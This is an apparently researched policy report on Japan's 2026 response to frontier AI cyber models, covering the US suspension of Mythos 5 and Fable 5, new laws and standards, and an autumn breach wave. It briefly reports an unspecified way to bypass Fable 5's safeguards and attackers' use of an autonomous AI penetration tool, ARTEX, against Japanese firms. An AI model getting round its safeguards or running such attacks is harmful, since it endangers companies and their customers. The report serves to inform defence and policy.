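Figures exist only for Glasswing as a whole, so they do not show how much of the work was Japanese. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the beginning of June. In October, *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026) gave a total of more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. The second figure may include less serious flaws, so comparing the two does not show how fast the programme sped up.

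Keeping unfixed flaws secret makes sense. But a yearly count of flaws found and repaired in government systems would help attackers very little, and the public could use it to judge whether the access had been worth the diplomatic effort.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. It also released Fable 5, which had the same base but passed requests about cybersecurity and some other dangerous subjects to a weaker model.

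Three days later the US government asked Anthropic to shut the models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic tried to negotiate, and a few hours later it received an export-control order, according to 新田 (Nitta) and 田邉 (Tanabe) of the Daiwa Institute of Research in *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not easily separate them from other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

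Anthropic believed the order was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the demonstration the company had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Nitta and Tanabe thought the company's political quarrel with the Trump administration may have played a part, though they acknowledged that the US government might have had reasons it did not publish.

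It is unclear how much Japan lost. Japan had received the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's restricted AI model Mythos still accessible to some early testers* reported that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos had confirmed they could still use the Preview. Nitta and Tanabe nevertheless wrote that the suspension had forced Japanese banks to rethink work they were just introducing. According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said on 16 June that a pause was "not necessarily a major issue", because testing was still at an early stage. The banks most likely lost an expected upgrade and some confidence, but little finished work.

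She was more worried that three days of worldwide release had made attacks more likely. The US government had not yet given Japan an official explanation, and she wanted Japan to be treated as well as any other country when it decided what to disclose. In the meantime, she wanted to speed up tests with "Company B", evidently OpenAI, which was already working with Japanese institutions under a limited release.

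The US government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic worked with the US government to widen access, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

### Can Japan rely on access that others control?

Taira had argued in May that Japan had to involve the American companies, but the June order showed the risk of relying on them. Nitta and Tanabe called it the first time Washington had used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model itself, and they stressed how little warning users had. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US and British governments beforehand, but the model still went offline within days. Even a Japanese company that had chosen its supplier carefully could have lost access.

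In August, experts advising on Japan's national security policy also warned that a foreign supplier might suspend its service, or that someone might extract data through it, according to OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security* (2026). They urged the government to secure continuous access and strengthen AI development at home.

Matsumoto had said on 3 June that cyber defence would not depend on Mythos alone and that Japan was also talking to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Using those companies' models would have worked in June, because the order affected only Anthropic's models, but it would not work under a ban on all the strongest American models. Nitta and Tanabe considered a one-off measure against Anthropic more likely than a broader ban, and the end of the controls two weeks later fits their view. They recommended keeping non-American models in reserve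 in case of a broader ban.

Nitta and Tanabe also advised companies to plan how they would switch models if one became unavailable. Before losing access to the first model, a bank would need a second contract, staff who know how often the replacement gives false alarms, and permission for them to show it the same code.

The damage also depends on what the bank uses AI for. A bank that searches its code for old flaws every few months can wait 19 days, but one that uses a model to monitor its logs at night needs a replacement the same evening. Banks could reasonably use a restricted foreign model for code searches while being much more careful about using one for monitoring.

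Developing Japanese models is a slower remedy. Nitta and Tanabe pointed out that the government's AI plan of December 2025 gave priority to domestic models, but most of its concrete measures concerned robots and factory data. In its revised plan of July, the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) likewise describes the original strategy as building on Japan's high-quality field data. This focus may be a sensible use of money, but it will not soon produce a substitute for Mythos. A weaker Japanese model could still be useful for code too sensitive to send abroad, especially if it ran on a company's own machines, as Nitta and Tanabe suggested for confidential work.

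Some services sold by Japanese companies still depend on American models. On 16 June SoftBank launched "Patching as a Service" through its telecom arm's joint venture with OpenAI, and planned to increase the staff from about 50 to about 1,000, according to Bridge of Reuters. The added staff could ease the shortage of engineers, which may be a bigger problem for a bank than lacking a model. But the product is based on OpenAI's models, so the US government could still interrupt it. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest backers and has a commercial interest in calling the service a national duty.

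### The terms at the end of 2026

Access became easier during the summer and autumn. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans enterprise customers' code and suggests patches (三村, *Anthropic、Mythos 5の防御利用を拡大*, 2026). This let companies have Mythos search their code without joining Glasswing. Glasswing's successor, the Cyber Verification Program, has offered vetted organisations the cyber abilities of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 since October.

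In November, Google offered Japan's government agencies, financial institutions and critical-infrastructure operators an alternative to Mythos. They would get early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and to CodeMender, a tool that helps find and repair flaws, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. The offer explicitly covers operators outside finance, whose access to Mythos had been uncertain since June.

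iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that in early November the government was planning to ask American AI companies for early access to data on vulnerabilities. Access to a model does not include access to what other users have already found with it. If the companies agree, Japanese operators could prepare for some flaws before a patch is out, without having to search for them.

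In June, Tanabe suggested in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026) that access to AI might split into two tiers. Anthropic's newest models, released on 9 November, follow that pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A small Japanese waterworks without a security team would probably have to rely on Fable's limited help or hire a security firm that has Mythos.

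## July to October 2026: from requests to binding duties

The requests that Japanese ministries sent out in May carried no penalties of their own. Between July and October the government wrote many of them into longer-lasting policy, but mostly as instructions to ministries, which affect companies only indirectly. New legal duties for the largest operators began on 1 October under the active cyber defence law, which parliament had passed almost eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

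### The revised AI Basic Plan

The AI Basic Plan sets out how the government will promote AI and deal with its risks. Japan's AI law of 2025 requires such a plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. The cabinet intends to revise it about once a year, but it published a draft revision after only six months, on 19 June, and adopted the final text on 14 July.

Officials wrote the draft with models such as Mythos "in mind", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The final plan doesn't name Mythos, and its official translation, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), refers instead to "highly capable frontier AI". The broader wording was sensible, since Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 by then and OpenAI's models raised much the same problem.

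The plan included most of Project YATA-Shield. The cabinet promised more alerts to operators and software vendors, more training, and closer work with foreign governments and AI developers. It also promised to extend the financial scheme to other sectors and to use frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems across the government. Twelve ministries and agencies share responsibility for these measures, including the foreign and education ministries, which had not signed the May alert to operators.

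The plan is clearer than the May package about what Japan AISI should do. The institute is to collect information on AI models' cybersecurity abilities and run its own tests. The cabinet also wants it to evaluate frontier models early, with national security in mind, and to gather reports of AI flaws and incidents from abroad. Ministries are supposed to use the results in their rules and guidelines.

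Such tests could have helped in May, when the NCO and the FSA both cited a British evaluation that newer results had already superseded. But the institute can test a restricted model only if the developer allows it, and the plan does not require any developer to do so. The cabinet promised to "expand staffing" by recruiting people with technical expertise, but did not repeat Takaichi's target of 200 staff. It also promised to keep reviewing its AI rules, including the AI law, as frontier models improve, which leaves it room to go further.

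In the June draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), the government wanted more autonomy in computing resources, data platforms and applications for defence, government and critical infrastructure. In July it added "models" to that list. The draft came out while a US export order was keeping Anthropic's two newest models offline, and the final text came two weeks after Washington lifted the order. The order may explain the addition, though the plan does not mention the order. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* also highlighted the cabinet's wish to avoid relying too much on particular countries or companies.

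None of this gives companies any action to take. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) observed that companies' own security teams carry the immediate burden while the government updates its defences.

### The unified standard of 31 July

On 31 July the Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, chaired by Takaichi, adopted a unified standard for critical infrastructure, a matching amendment to the older action plan, a policy on threat hunting and a yearly plan. She told the ministers that cyberattacks "do not wait for our preparations", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection*.

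The action plan had encouraged operators to protect themselves voluntarily. The standard has a different legal basis, Article 26 of the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, and mainly sets duties for ministries. Shimizu and Ishikawa describe two parts. The first governs the ministries' own work. About once a year, the NCO and each ministry that oversees a sector draw up a plan for that sector, in which the ministry identifies the operators covered. The lawyers expect ministries to identify them by name. The second part lists what every sector's safety rules must contain. Ministries and industry associations write those rules, and operators follow them.

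Naming the operators may be the most useful change. A fixed list, which ministries lacked in May, lets them at least count the operators that have rehearsed a recovery or reviewed their old flaws, and ask the others why they have not.

#### What operators have to do

The items for sector rules fall under six headings:

- Governance: a security policy, money and staff, audits, and control of suppliers.
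- Identification: risk assessment, information on threats, and management of vulnerabilities.
- Protection: access control, encryption, backups, logs, and secure use of cloud services.
- Detection: continuous monitoring and analysis of what it finds.
- Response and recovery: continuity plans, incident reports and restoration.
- Changes in technology and threats: measures that take account of developments such as faster and larger attacks through the misuse of AI.

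The first five headings follow version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which is American and widely used. Only the last heading mentions AI, and it does not specify a test, a tool or a time limit. Its general wording will stay relevant longer than a list of models would, but an operator could comply by doing very little. Most of what would help against an attacker with AI is under the other headings, particularly detection and recovery. The standard assumes that nobody can stop every attack, so operators have to keep the damage within tolerable limits.

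In August the NCO published more detailed draft guidelines, with 150 measures, and planned to finish them by the end of September, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2026). The NCO warned that closed networks "are not necessarily safe", as the transport ministry had done in May, and suggested insurance against cyberattacks. *Japan Outlines Measures to Protect Infrastructure From Cyberattacks* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026), a summary from a centre at George Mason University in the United States, adds that the draft discourages ransom payments and calls for defences to keep up with attacks that use advanced AI. The government hoped that industry groups and agencies would refer to the guidelines, but it did not order operators to follow them.

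#### From the standard to a city hall

How far the standard binds an operator depends on the kind of rule its ministry writes. It would bind local governments only weakly. In a paper of 8 June, the Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry said it planned to add the standard to its guideline on municipal security policies from October. The existing guideline has nine headings based on an international standard, ISO/IEC 27001, and concentrates on keeping intruders out.

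The ministry's officials proposed keeping the headings and adding more on what happens after an intruder gets in. They were considering advice on keeping track of equipment and flaws, monitoring constantly for early signs of an attack, and linking the response to continuity plans. Each municipality would then have to change its own policy, for which it is legally responsible. The ministry can press a municipality that does nothing, but the guideline carries no penalty. By contrast, the Waterworks Act already requires water suppliers to meet technical standards on cybersecurity, so anything the transport ministry added to those standards would be legally binding.

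#### Why there are now 16 sectors

Japan has two overlapping lists of essential industries. One is the critical-infrastructure list in the action plan, which had 15 sectors. The other comes from the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, under which the government designates individual companies and screens their important equipment before they install it. The act also covers 15 fields, including postal services, which were missing from the critical-infrastructure list. The headquarters decided that companies designated under the act should in principle also count as critical infrastructure, so postal services became the sixteenth sector.

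Chemicals and local government services are critical infrastructure but are not fields under the economic security act. Medical care was already critical infrastructure, and parliament amended the act in June to add it as a field. The change must take effect within 18 months of 17 June 2026. The differences between the two lists matter because the economic security list determines which fields are covered by the duties that began in October.

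#### Did the standard take effect?

Shimizu and Ishikawa wrote on 4 September that they expected the standard to take effect in October, after public comment. The Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry was also aiming for October. There appears to be no public confirmation that the standard took effect on time. Even if it did, operators would notice little until their ministries named them and rewrote the sector rules, which may take months.

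### Threat hunting and the yearly plan

In May the government recommended threat hunting, the search for intruders who have set off no alarm, to operators that wanted to go beyond the basics. Under the new policy, the state will support threat hunting with training, practice, and its own analysis of threats and attack methods. This support will be available to government bodies, infrastructure operators, and other companies whose secrets could gravely harm the country if leaked.

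The NCO's reason, according to Jiji, was that in some recent cases malicious software had reached control systems in the deepest part of a network and stayed hidden there for a long time. A patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so an operator could follow all the patching advice and still have one. The policy does not require companies to hunt for intruders. It does address the shortage of experienced people, which was the main obstacle to the May recommendation, but training them will take time.

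The two priorities of the yearly plan, *Cybersecurity 2026*, are Project YATA-Shield and cybersecurity's place in the government's growth strategy. Under the second, the government wants to rate how well suppliers protect themselves, certify trustworthy security services and build a shared system for incident reports. It also wants local governments, small companies, hospitals and universities to share specialists and know-how, as the LDP had proposed in May.

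Priority status helps mainly inside the government. MLex's *Japan adopts threat-hunting policy, cybersecurity priorities* (2026) reported that the headquarters adopted budget priorities at the same meeting, so a ministry that wants money for AI-based checks can now cite a cabinet-level document. The yearly plan is not addressed to companies, so it does not bind them.

### A law older than Mythos

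The active cyber defence law began with Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022. In slides on the law, the NCO quotes the strategy's aim of matching or surpassing the leading Western countries in responding to cyberattacks, and of stopping the most serious ones before they do damage. The strategy already contained the law's main ideas: companies would report attacks to the government, and the state would use data from telecom carriers to find suspicious servers and have the power to break into and disable them.

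Mythos came up only when parliament was amending the economic security act in 2026. According to a Cabinet Secretariat document, committees of the lower house on 15 May and the upper house on 9 June attached resolutions that named Claude Mythos. They asked the government to strengthen protection in each infrastructure field, and to examine whether the economic security rules and the 2025 active cyber defence law could together deal with such models. The upper house committee also asked for more support, including money, for hospitals in financial difficulty. Such resolutions are not law, so they added no duties. But they suggest that many lawmakers saw the 2025 law as part of the answer to Mythos, though its drafters could not have planned for the model.

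#### Who has to comply

According to the law firm Miyake, a company has new duties if the government has designated it under the economic security act and it uses at least one "specified important computer" in the business for which it was designated. The government had designated 258 companies and public bodies by 1 July 2026.

The designation thresholds are high. A bank qualifies with ¥10 trillion in deposits, 10 million accounts or 10,000 cash machines. A water supplier has to serve more than a million people, so Tokyo, Yokohama and Osaka are covered as owners of waterworks. Only five railway companies qualify, all from the JR group. The duties therefore leave out most of the small banks, towns and utilities that received the May alerts. Hospitals will be added when the June amendment takes effect, but the government is considering only advanced-treatment hospitals.

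Starting with the largest operators makes sense because a failure at one of them affects the most people and they have the staff to handle the paperwork. It also leaves the operators least able to protect themselves with only advice.

#### Registering computers

The term "specified important computer" covers the machine that runs a power station or a bank's ledger. It can also include the firewall or remote-access device through which an attacker might enter, the system that checks employees' passwords, and other machines on the same part of the network. A rented cloud service may qualify, because the definition covers computers a company uses even if it doesn't own them. Companies have to work out for themselves which computers meet the definition.

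They then have to tell their ministry the product's name, maker and device type, and how it relates to the important equipment. The deadline is 31 March 2027 for systems already in use on 1 October 2026, and generally four months after installation for new ones.

A register like this could shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation. If someone finds a serious flaw in a remote-access product, officials should be able to see which operators use it and warn them directly. But the register will be incomplete until next spring, and even then it will not cover everything. Products designed for a single company and unknown on the market may be exempt. That exemption matters little, because no other company would need a warning about a flaw in such a product.

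#### Reporting attacks

Companies must report attacks on these computers to their ministry and to the prime minister, for whom the NCO handles the reports. For some important types of device, they may also have to report failed attacks and malicious software that they removed at once.

The first report is due "promptly" after the company recognises the incident, and a detailed one within 30 days. In a draft explanation published in July, the government took "promptly" to mean as soon as possible for attacks that flood a service with traffic, and three to five days for ransomware and other cases. The reporting period begins when the company knows enough to judge reasonably that it has a reportable incident, so an automatic alarm alone does not trigger it.

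In Miyake's example, a cloud provider notices suspicious traffic on Monday but doesn't tell its customer until Thursday. If the customer recognises the incident that day and takes the full five days to report it, its first report reaches the government the following Tuesday, eight days after the provider noticed the traffic. In British tests later in the year, an AI model took over a well-configured network in less than a day, and by November Takaichi wanted reports within hours.

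The law firm advises writing a fixed notification deadline into contracts with cloud and monitoring companies. On 18 August, the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, asked the government to spell out how operators and their technology providers divide responsibility for reporting.

#### What happens to a company that ignores the rules

If a company reports late, the government first orders it to correct the failure. The company commits a crime only if it disobeys that order, and the fine is up to ¥2 million. A company that refuses officials' requests for reports or documents, or lies in response, can be fined up to ¥300,000. Both fines are small for a megabank, so the ministries' wider power over these companies and the embarrassment of a public order probably do more to make them comply.

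Software vendors face milder duties. If a flaw in a product affects important computers, the responsible minister can ask the vendor to act, even if it is based abroad. The vendor must try to answer requests for information. In a separate change to the Basic Act, parliament gave vendors a general duty to try to help their users stay secure. The economy ministry and the NCO published guidelines on this duty on 31 March 2026, a week before the Mythos announcement. They cover secure design, lists of software components, and the rapid repair of flaws. The May alert to vendors therefore had more backing in law and guidance than its text suggested, but a vendor that is slow to write a patch still faces no fine.

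#### What the state itself may do

Since 1 October, the law has allowed the police and the Self-Defence Forces, under certain conditions, to enter computers used in an attack and stop attackers from using them. Private companies did not get the same right, so a bank still cannot legally break into an attacker's server.

The rules on communications data start later, by 23 November 2027. They will let the government analyse certain communications involving foreign countries to detect attacks. If the government asks, designated operators and telecom carriers will have to discuss a data-sharing agreement unless they have good reason to refuse, but they will not have to sign one. An independent commission to oversee these powers has existed since 1 April 2026.

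### What binds whom

The May alert from the NCO and its co-signatories was only a request, like the letter to banks. The later instruments vary much more in how binding they are.

| Instrument | Addressed to | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert of 18 May | Critical-infrastructure operators, defence companies, designated infrastructure companies | No |
| Request of 22 May | Financial institutions | No, though it comes from their supervisor |
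| AI Basic Plan, 14 July | Ministries and agencies | Directs the government; no duty on AI developers or operators |
| Unified standard, 31 July | Ministries; operators through sector rules | Binds ministries; for operators it depends on the sector rule |
| Guidelines with 150 measures, draft of August | Operators, industry groups and agencies | No |
| Threat-hunting policy, 31 July | Government bodies, operators, some other companies | No duty on companies; promises state support |
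| *Cybersecurity 2026*, 31 July | Ministries and agencies | Directs the government |
| Active cyber defence law: registration and reports, from 1 October | Designated operators that use important computers | Yes, with fines for disobeying an order |
| Active cyber defence law: flaws in products | Software and equipment suppliers | Only a duty to make an effort |
| Powers to disable attackers' systems, from 1 October | Police and Self-Defence Forces | A power of the state; no duty on companies |
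| Active cyber defence law: communications data, by 23 November 2027 | Government, carriers, designated operators | A duty to discuss an agreement, but not to sign it |

### Can the government connect the signs in time?

A week after the duties began, the security company Recorded Future questioned whether the new system would work fast enough. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (Recorded Future, 2026) examined Chinese, North Korean and Russian operations linked to Japan and found that the signs of one campaign were often scattered among victims, foreign subsidiaries, suppliers, telecom carriers, hosting companies and government agencies. It judged, with moderate confidence, that the main limit on the law would be how quickly those signs could be connected to recognise a campaign and warn the next target.

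They also pointed out that the rules on communications data will start more than a year after reporting begins. The police can already disable an attacker's server, but until those rules apply, they will depend more on victims, carriers, foreign partners and their own investigations to identify it.

Recorded Future expects attackers to respond by moving to places that the reporting duty covers poorly, including foreign subsidiaries, undesignated suppliers, individual employees, consumer platforms and short-term rented servers. For example, an intruder might spend weeks inside a railway's small maintenance contractor before touching the railway itself, and the contractor would have no duty under this law to tell the NCO. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has an interest in describing gaps that such intelligence could fill, and its forecast is untested. But the gap in coverage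 is real, because it follows from the list of who has to report.

The government does not appear to have answered the criticism. Some of its existing plans would help. The yearly plan includes a shared system for incident reports, meant for this kind of work, and ministries have been introducing a common form for ransomware and traffic-flooding attacks so that victims do not have to write several reports. Neither measure covers suppliers that have no duty to report. For now, an operator that wants to be told about an intrusion at its maintenance firm has to require this by contract, and small operators have little bargaining power to do so.

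## October to December 2026: a wave of attacks and an emergency package

When reporting duties for the largest operators began on 1 October 2026, Japan was already facing a wave of data breaches. Most of the known victims were shops, websites and service companies that the duties did not cover. By early November, dozens of companies and government agencies had reported intrusions, and ministers had adopted a second package of measures. The May package had concentrated on 15 sectors, but the new one was meant to help any company that attackers might reach.

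### The attacks from July to November

The July attack on the food company Nichirei was one of several that preceded Hayashi's letter to governors and mayors on 4 August. Attacks then became more frequent. *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026) reports that the Japanese IT company Macnica counted 119 attacks in the year to 6 October, compared with 86 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. About 80 of the 119 had come since July.

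The Yomiuri newspaper and the security firm Trend Micro found more cases but a smaller increase. Kageyama (2026) reported in *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* that they had already counted more than 500 cases by early October, compared with 473 in 2025 and 503 in 2024. Both counts point to a record year, though they evidently use different definitions and neither can include attacks that victims kept quiet or have not noticed.

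The table lists the largest breaches with published figures. The number for Times Car comes from Kageyama and the rest from News On Japan's *Japan to Establish Cyber Rescue Team to Combat Rising Cyberattacks*. The last column shows whether the victim's business is in one of the 15 sectors that the May package covered.

| Victim | Business | Possibly exposed | In the 15 sectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
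| Arara | Email distribution | 77 million email address records | No |
| Adventure | Travel booking | 14.64 million sets of personal information | No |
| Daiichikosho | Karaoke | 8.72 million customers | No |
| Nojima | Electronics shops | 7 million customer records | No |
| Times Car | Car sharing | 6.6 million member accounts | No |
| Bookoff | Second-hand shops | Up to 6.43 million customers | No |
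| JR East | Railway | 6.09 million accounts | Yes |
| @cosme | Cosmetics website | 3 million users | No |
| JR Kyushu | Railway | 1.3 million accounts | Yes |
| Suntory | Drinks | 90,000 people, including employees | No |

These figures add up to about 131 million records, more than Japan's population, but one person may appear in several of the lists, and many of the figures are upper limits. The records also differ greatly in value to a thief. A stolen email address mainly attracts spam and phishing, whereas the Times Car data included images of driving licences, according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several companies said they had found no misuse when they announced their breaches, but this is only mildly reassuring because a thief can keep a licence image for months before using it.

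Early figures also changed. In mid-October, Stanciuc put JR East's loss at 1.67 million email addresses. Three weeks later, News On Japan reported 6.09 million accounts. The company may have found more damage, or the two numbers may measure different things.

The convenience-store chain Lawson and the brokerage Daiwa Securities also reported leaks. The most serious known case in the public sector was the September breach at the Digital Agency.

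#### Breaches that spread through suppliers

Some of the victims lost data that was held on other companies' computers. On 7 October IDC Frontier, the SoftBank cloud company whose breach affected 495 companies and local governments, reported a ransomware attack. Stanciuc reported that the attack stopped Nissui Logistics' logistics system at 17 sites and took Ibaraki Prefecture's websites offline. News On Japan traced both railway breaches to the same attack. Arara sends emails for retailers, food companies and others, so its breach exposed many other businesses' address lists.

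IDC Frontier's customers could not patch its machines, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many companies had neglected their own security.

### How the attackers worked, and whether they used AI

Victims published little about how they were attacked. IDC Frontier named ransomware, but most of the other announcements reportedly mentioned only "unauthorised access", which could mean a stolen password, an unpatched flaw or a badly designed website.

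The most detailed technical evidence comes from the security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (2026), in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認*. On 14 October it had inferred from forensic logs that AI had probably carried out attacks on Japanese companies. Five days later it reported finding an AI system called ARTEX on infrastructure that the attackers had used. ARTEX does penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and can work without a person directing each step. Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks* describes ARTEX as Chinese and reports that its developer has said it designed the tool to help organisations improve their defences.

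The attackers had used this infrastructure against about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran sites in the same line of business. GMO's investigators then looked for similar set-ups and found six more attack servers that used AI and concentrated on Japan. Two mainly targeted online shops, one of them along with media and logistics companies. Three targeted sectors such as digital gifts, loyalty points, retail, education and printing, and the sixth targeted insurance and finance. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reported that eight companies in GMO's findings disclosed leaks in September or October.

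This is good evidence that attackers used AI against some Japanese companies. In the title of its post, GMO goes further and attributes many of the recent intrusions to AI. That may be true, but GMO acknowledged that it could describe only what it had observed. Being on a target list also does not prove that an attack succeeded. GMO sells penetration tests, so it gains from public concern about such attacks. Its parent, GMO Internet Group, was also a victim, and Japan Today reported that a hacker had demanded $50 million from it.

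GMO compared its findings with a report by the American security firm CrowdStrike, which had found ARTEX in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions that began in late September. GMO inferred that attackers were running separate campaigns for different countries and industries, each with its own servers. The use of ARTEX in both countries does not show that the same people were responsible, since different groups can use the same software.

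News reports sometimes confused events in Japan and South Korea. In an account of Japan's troubles, Martins mentions nine banks hacked with AI, but the figure comes from a Reuters report about South Korea.

#### No established link to Mythos

ARTEX is a different product from Mythos, and finding it on a server does not by itself show which AI model it used. Officials have not identified the model in their main public statements. Takaichi told ministers on 6 November that the government had to keep up with the speed of attacks in the AI era, but she did not mention Mythos or any other model then or when she ordered the package on 26 October. Both speeches are on the Prime Minister's Office website.

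The attackers had also not been identified. In October Takaichi called for cooperation with allies to identify them. On the day ministers adopted the package, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation into the large leaks, according to *AIにはAIで対抗を*, an article on the smartphone news site すまほん!! (2026). Until investigators publish something more specific, any link between these breaches and Mythos is speculation.

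A more ordinary explanation, poor basic security, has better support. The government acknowledged in the package that basic security had been inadequate in many of the recent cases, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). In *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (Jxck, 2026), a web engineer who goes by Jxck similarly wrote that many of the known cases involved design mistakes or outdated software, and that not all of them were attacks that only AI could have carried out.

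The two explanations are compatible, because an AI tool lets attackers cheaply try familiar weaknesses on many websites, which is profitable as long as many sites still have them. Britain's cybersecurity agency described something similar in November. Old flaws and poor design may have contributed more to the autumn attacks than the flood of newly discovered flaws that Japanese officials had prepared for in May.

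### The warnings of 9 October

On 9 October the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) sent ministries a warning to pass on to local public bodies and private companies. Kageyama reported that the NCO asked for up-to-date protection, strong passwords and tighter security at suppliers, and said that AI was making vulnerabilities more complex. Most of this repeated the May alert, but a newer point was that attackers had posed as people defending against cyberattacks, so victims had to be careful even about offers of help.

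Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for digital transformation and cybersecurity, also told the public that week, "Everyone must become vigilant about protecting your own information yourself." This is sound advice about passwords, but a Times Car member could do nothing about a licence image the company already held.

The Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters held an emergency meeting on the same day. Its head, Masaaki Taira, said that Japan was in "a state of emergency in cyber space". This was a party statement and gave the government no extra powers. The party also called for a government task force to strengthen defences against AI, according to Martins.

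Eight days earlier, the police and the Self-Defence Forces had gained the power to disable attackers' systems, as Yusuke Nakanishi, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, pointed out on 7 October. Takaichi told ministers on 26 October that once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would consider every option, including disabling systems. That condition matters because an attacker may rent a server for a few days or work through another victim's computer, so officials need to know whose machine they are about to disable.

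### The package of 6 November

Takaichi ordered the package at the first meeting of a new group of cabinet ministers and wanted it by the following week. The ministers adopted it on 6 November at their second meeting, which the Cabinet Secretariat had scheduled for half an hour. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, called it the starting point for a society with some of the world's strongest cyber resilience, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026).

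The emergency package has four parts: thorough basic security with the help of AI, better information gathering and investigation, a more strategic response to attacks, and support for victims. The first is close to the May package. Most of the new ideas are in the other three, particularly teams that can visit or contact companies.

| Team | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach Team | NCO officials | Advise companies that attackers have hit or may hit next |
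| Public-private cyber rescue squad | Experts from government and business | Help victims in the first stage of an attack |
| Joint response team | NCO, ministries, police, defence ministry and Self-Defence Forces | Help organisations that face serious attacks, especially ones affecting national security |
| Fast Forensic Force | Police | Save logs and other evidence early |
| Top Gun team | Security experts at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Test systems by attacking them, with AI among the tools |

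#### Who would come to a victim's aid

Suppose a mail-order company with 80 employees finds on a Saturday that its order system is down and someone is demanding money. Its two IT employees want to wipe the servers and restore them from a backup. That would let the company process orders again, but it might destroy the logs that show how the intruder got in, and the restored system could have the same weakness. Police from the Fast Forensic Force could copy the logs first. Experts from the rescue squad could help decide which machines to disconnect, look for other ways in, and check that the backup is clean.

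The joint response team would probably not help, because a breach at a mail-order company seldom affects national security. The team would have more reason to get involved if the intruder had used the company to reach a defence supplier. Its mix of members would then be useful, since the police can investigate the crime and the Self-Defence Forces help disable attackers' systems.

This division of labour is partly guesswork. Jxck observed that several of the teams sound alike and that nobody outside government yet knew what skills they would have or how far their help would go. The government plans to set up a secretariat for the rescue squad, which received the most news coverage, by the end of the financial year in March 2027, so companies attacked this winter may have to manage without the squad.

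Jxck expected the most useful service for an ordinary web business to be the "cybersecurity help squad" for small companies, which the economy ministry already supports. The package adds help with recovery and backups. Small companies lack staff for these jobs, and a ransomware victim with a working backup may not need to consider paying.

#### Contact points for companies and the public

On 30 October, a week before ministers adopted the package, the NCO opened a website listing where victims can get help. Companies can go to the police, get free advice from the IPA and small-business support centres, or use a contact point at the ministry for their industry. Members of the public can start with their local consumer centre, which directs them to the right office if a company has leaked their data.

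Takaichi wanted victims to get the support they needed no matter which office they contacted first. This will depend on how well the offices pass cases to one another. A consumer centre, for example, can explain how to watch for fraudulent bills, but it cannot find out whether a thief has used an image of someone's licence to open a bank account. Jxck thought the contact points might still be the most valuable part of the package, since many companies have no idea what to do when an attack begins.

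The government wants companies to delete personal information they no longer need, so that a breach does less harm. Unlike faster patching, this protects customers even against an attack that nobody foresaw. Japan's privacy regulator aims to revise its security guideline in January 2027. The government also wants more businesses to check identity electronically with the chip in a My Number card, the national identity card. Businesses that do so have less reason to store pictures of licences.

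#### What the ¥10 billion pays for

ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) described a package of ¥10 billion (about $63 million), but that is only the reserve money for the most urgent work. Jxck, citing the finance ministry, says ¥4.1 billion of it is for police equipment, ¥3.8 billion for the Digital Agency's systems, and ¥2 billion for AI-based checks of important systems at government bodies.

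So nearly all of the first money goes to the state's own equipment and systems. Better-equipped police may help victims, but none of the three items directly funds the rescue squad or repairs at small companies. Takaichi asked the finance minister to keep working on funding for the rest. Officials put the plan together in less than two weeks, so leaving some funding unsettled was unavoidable, but it makes the size of the new help uncertain.

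### The Outreach Team

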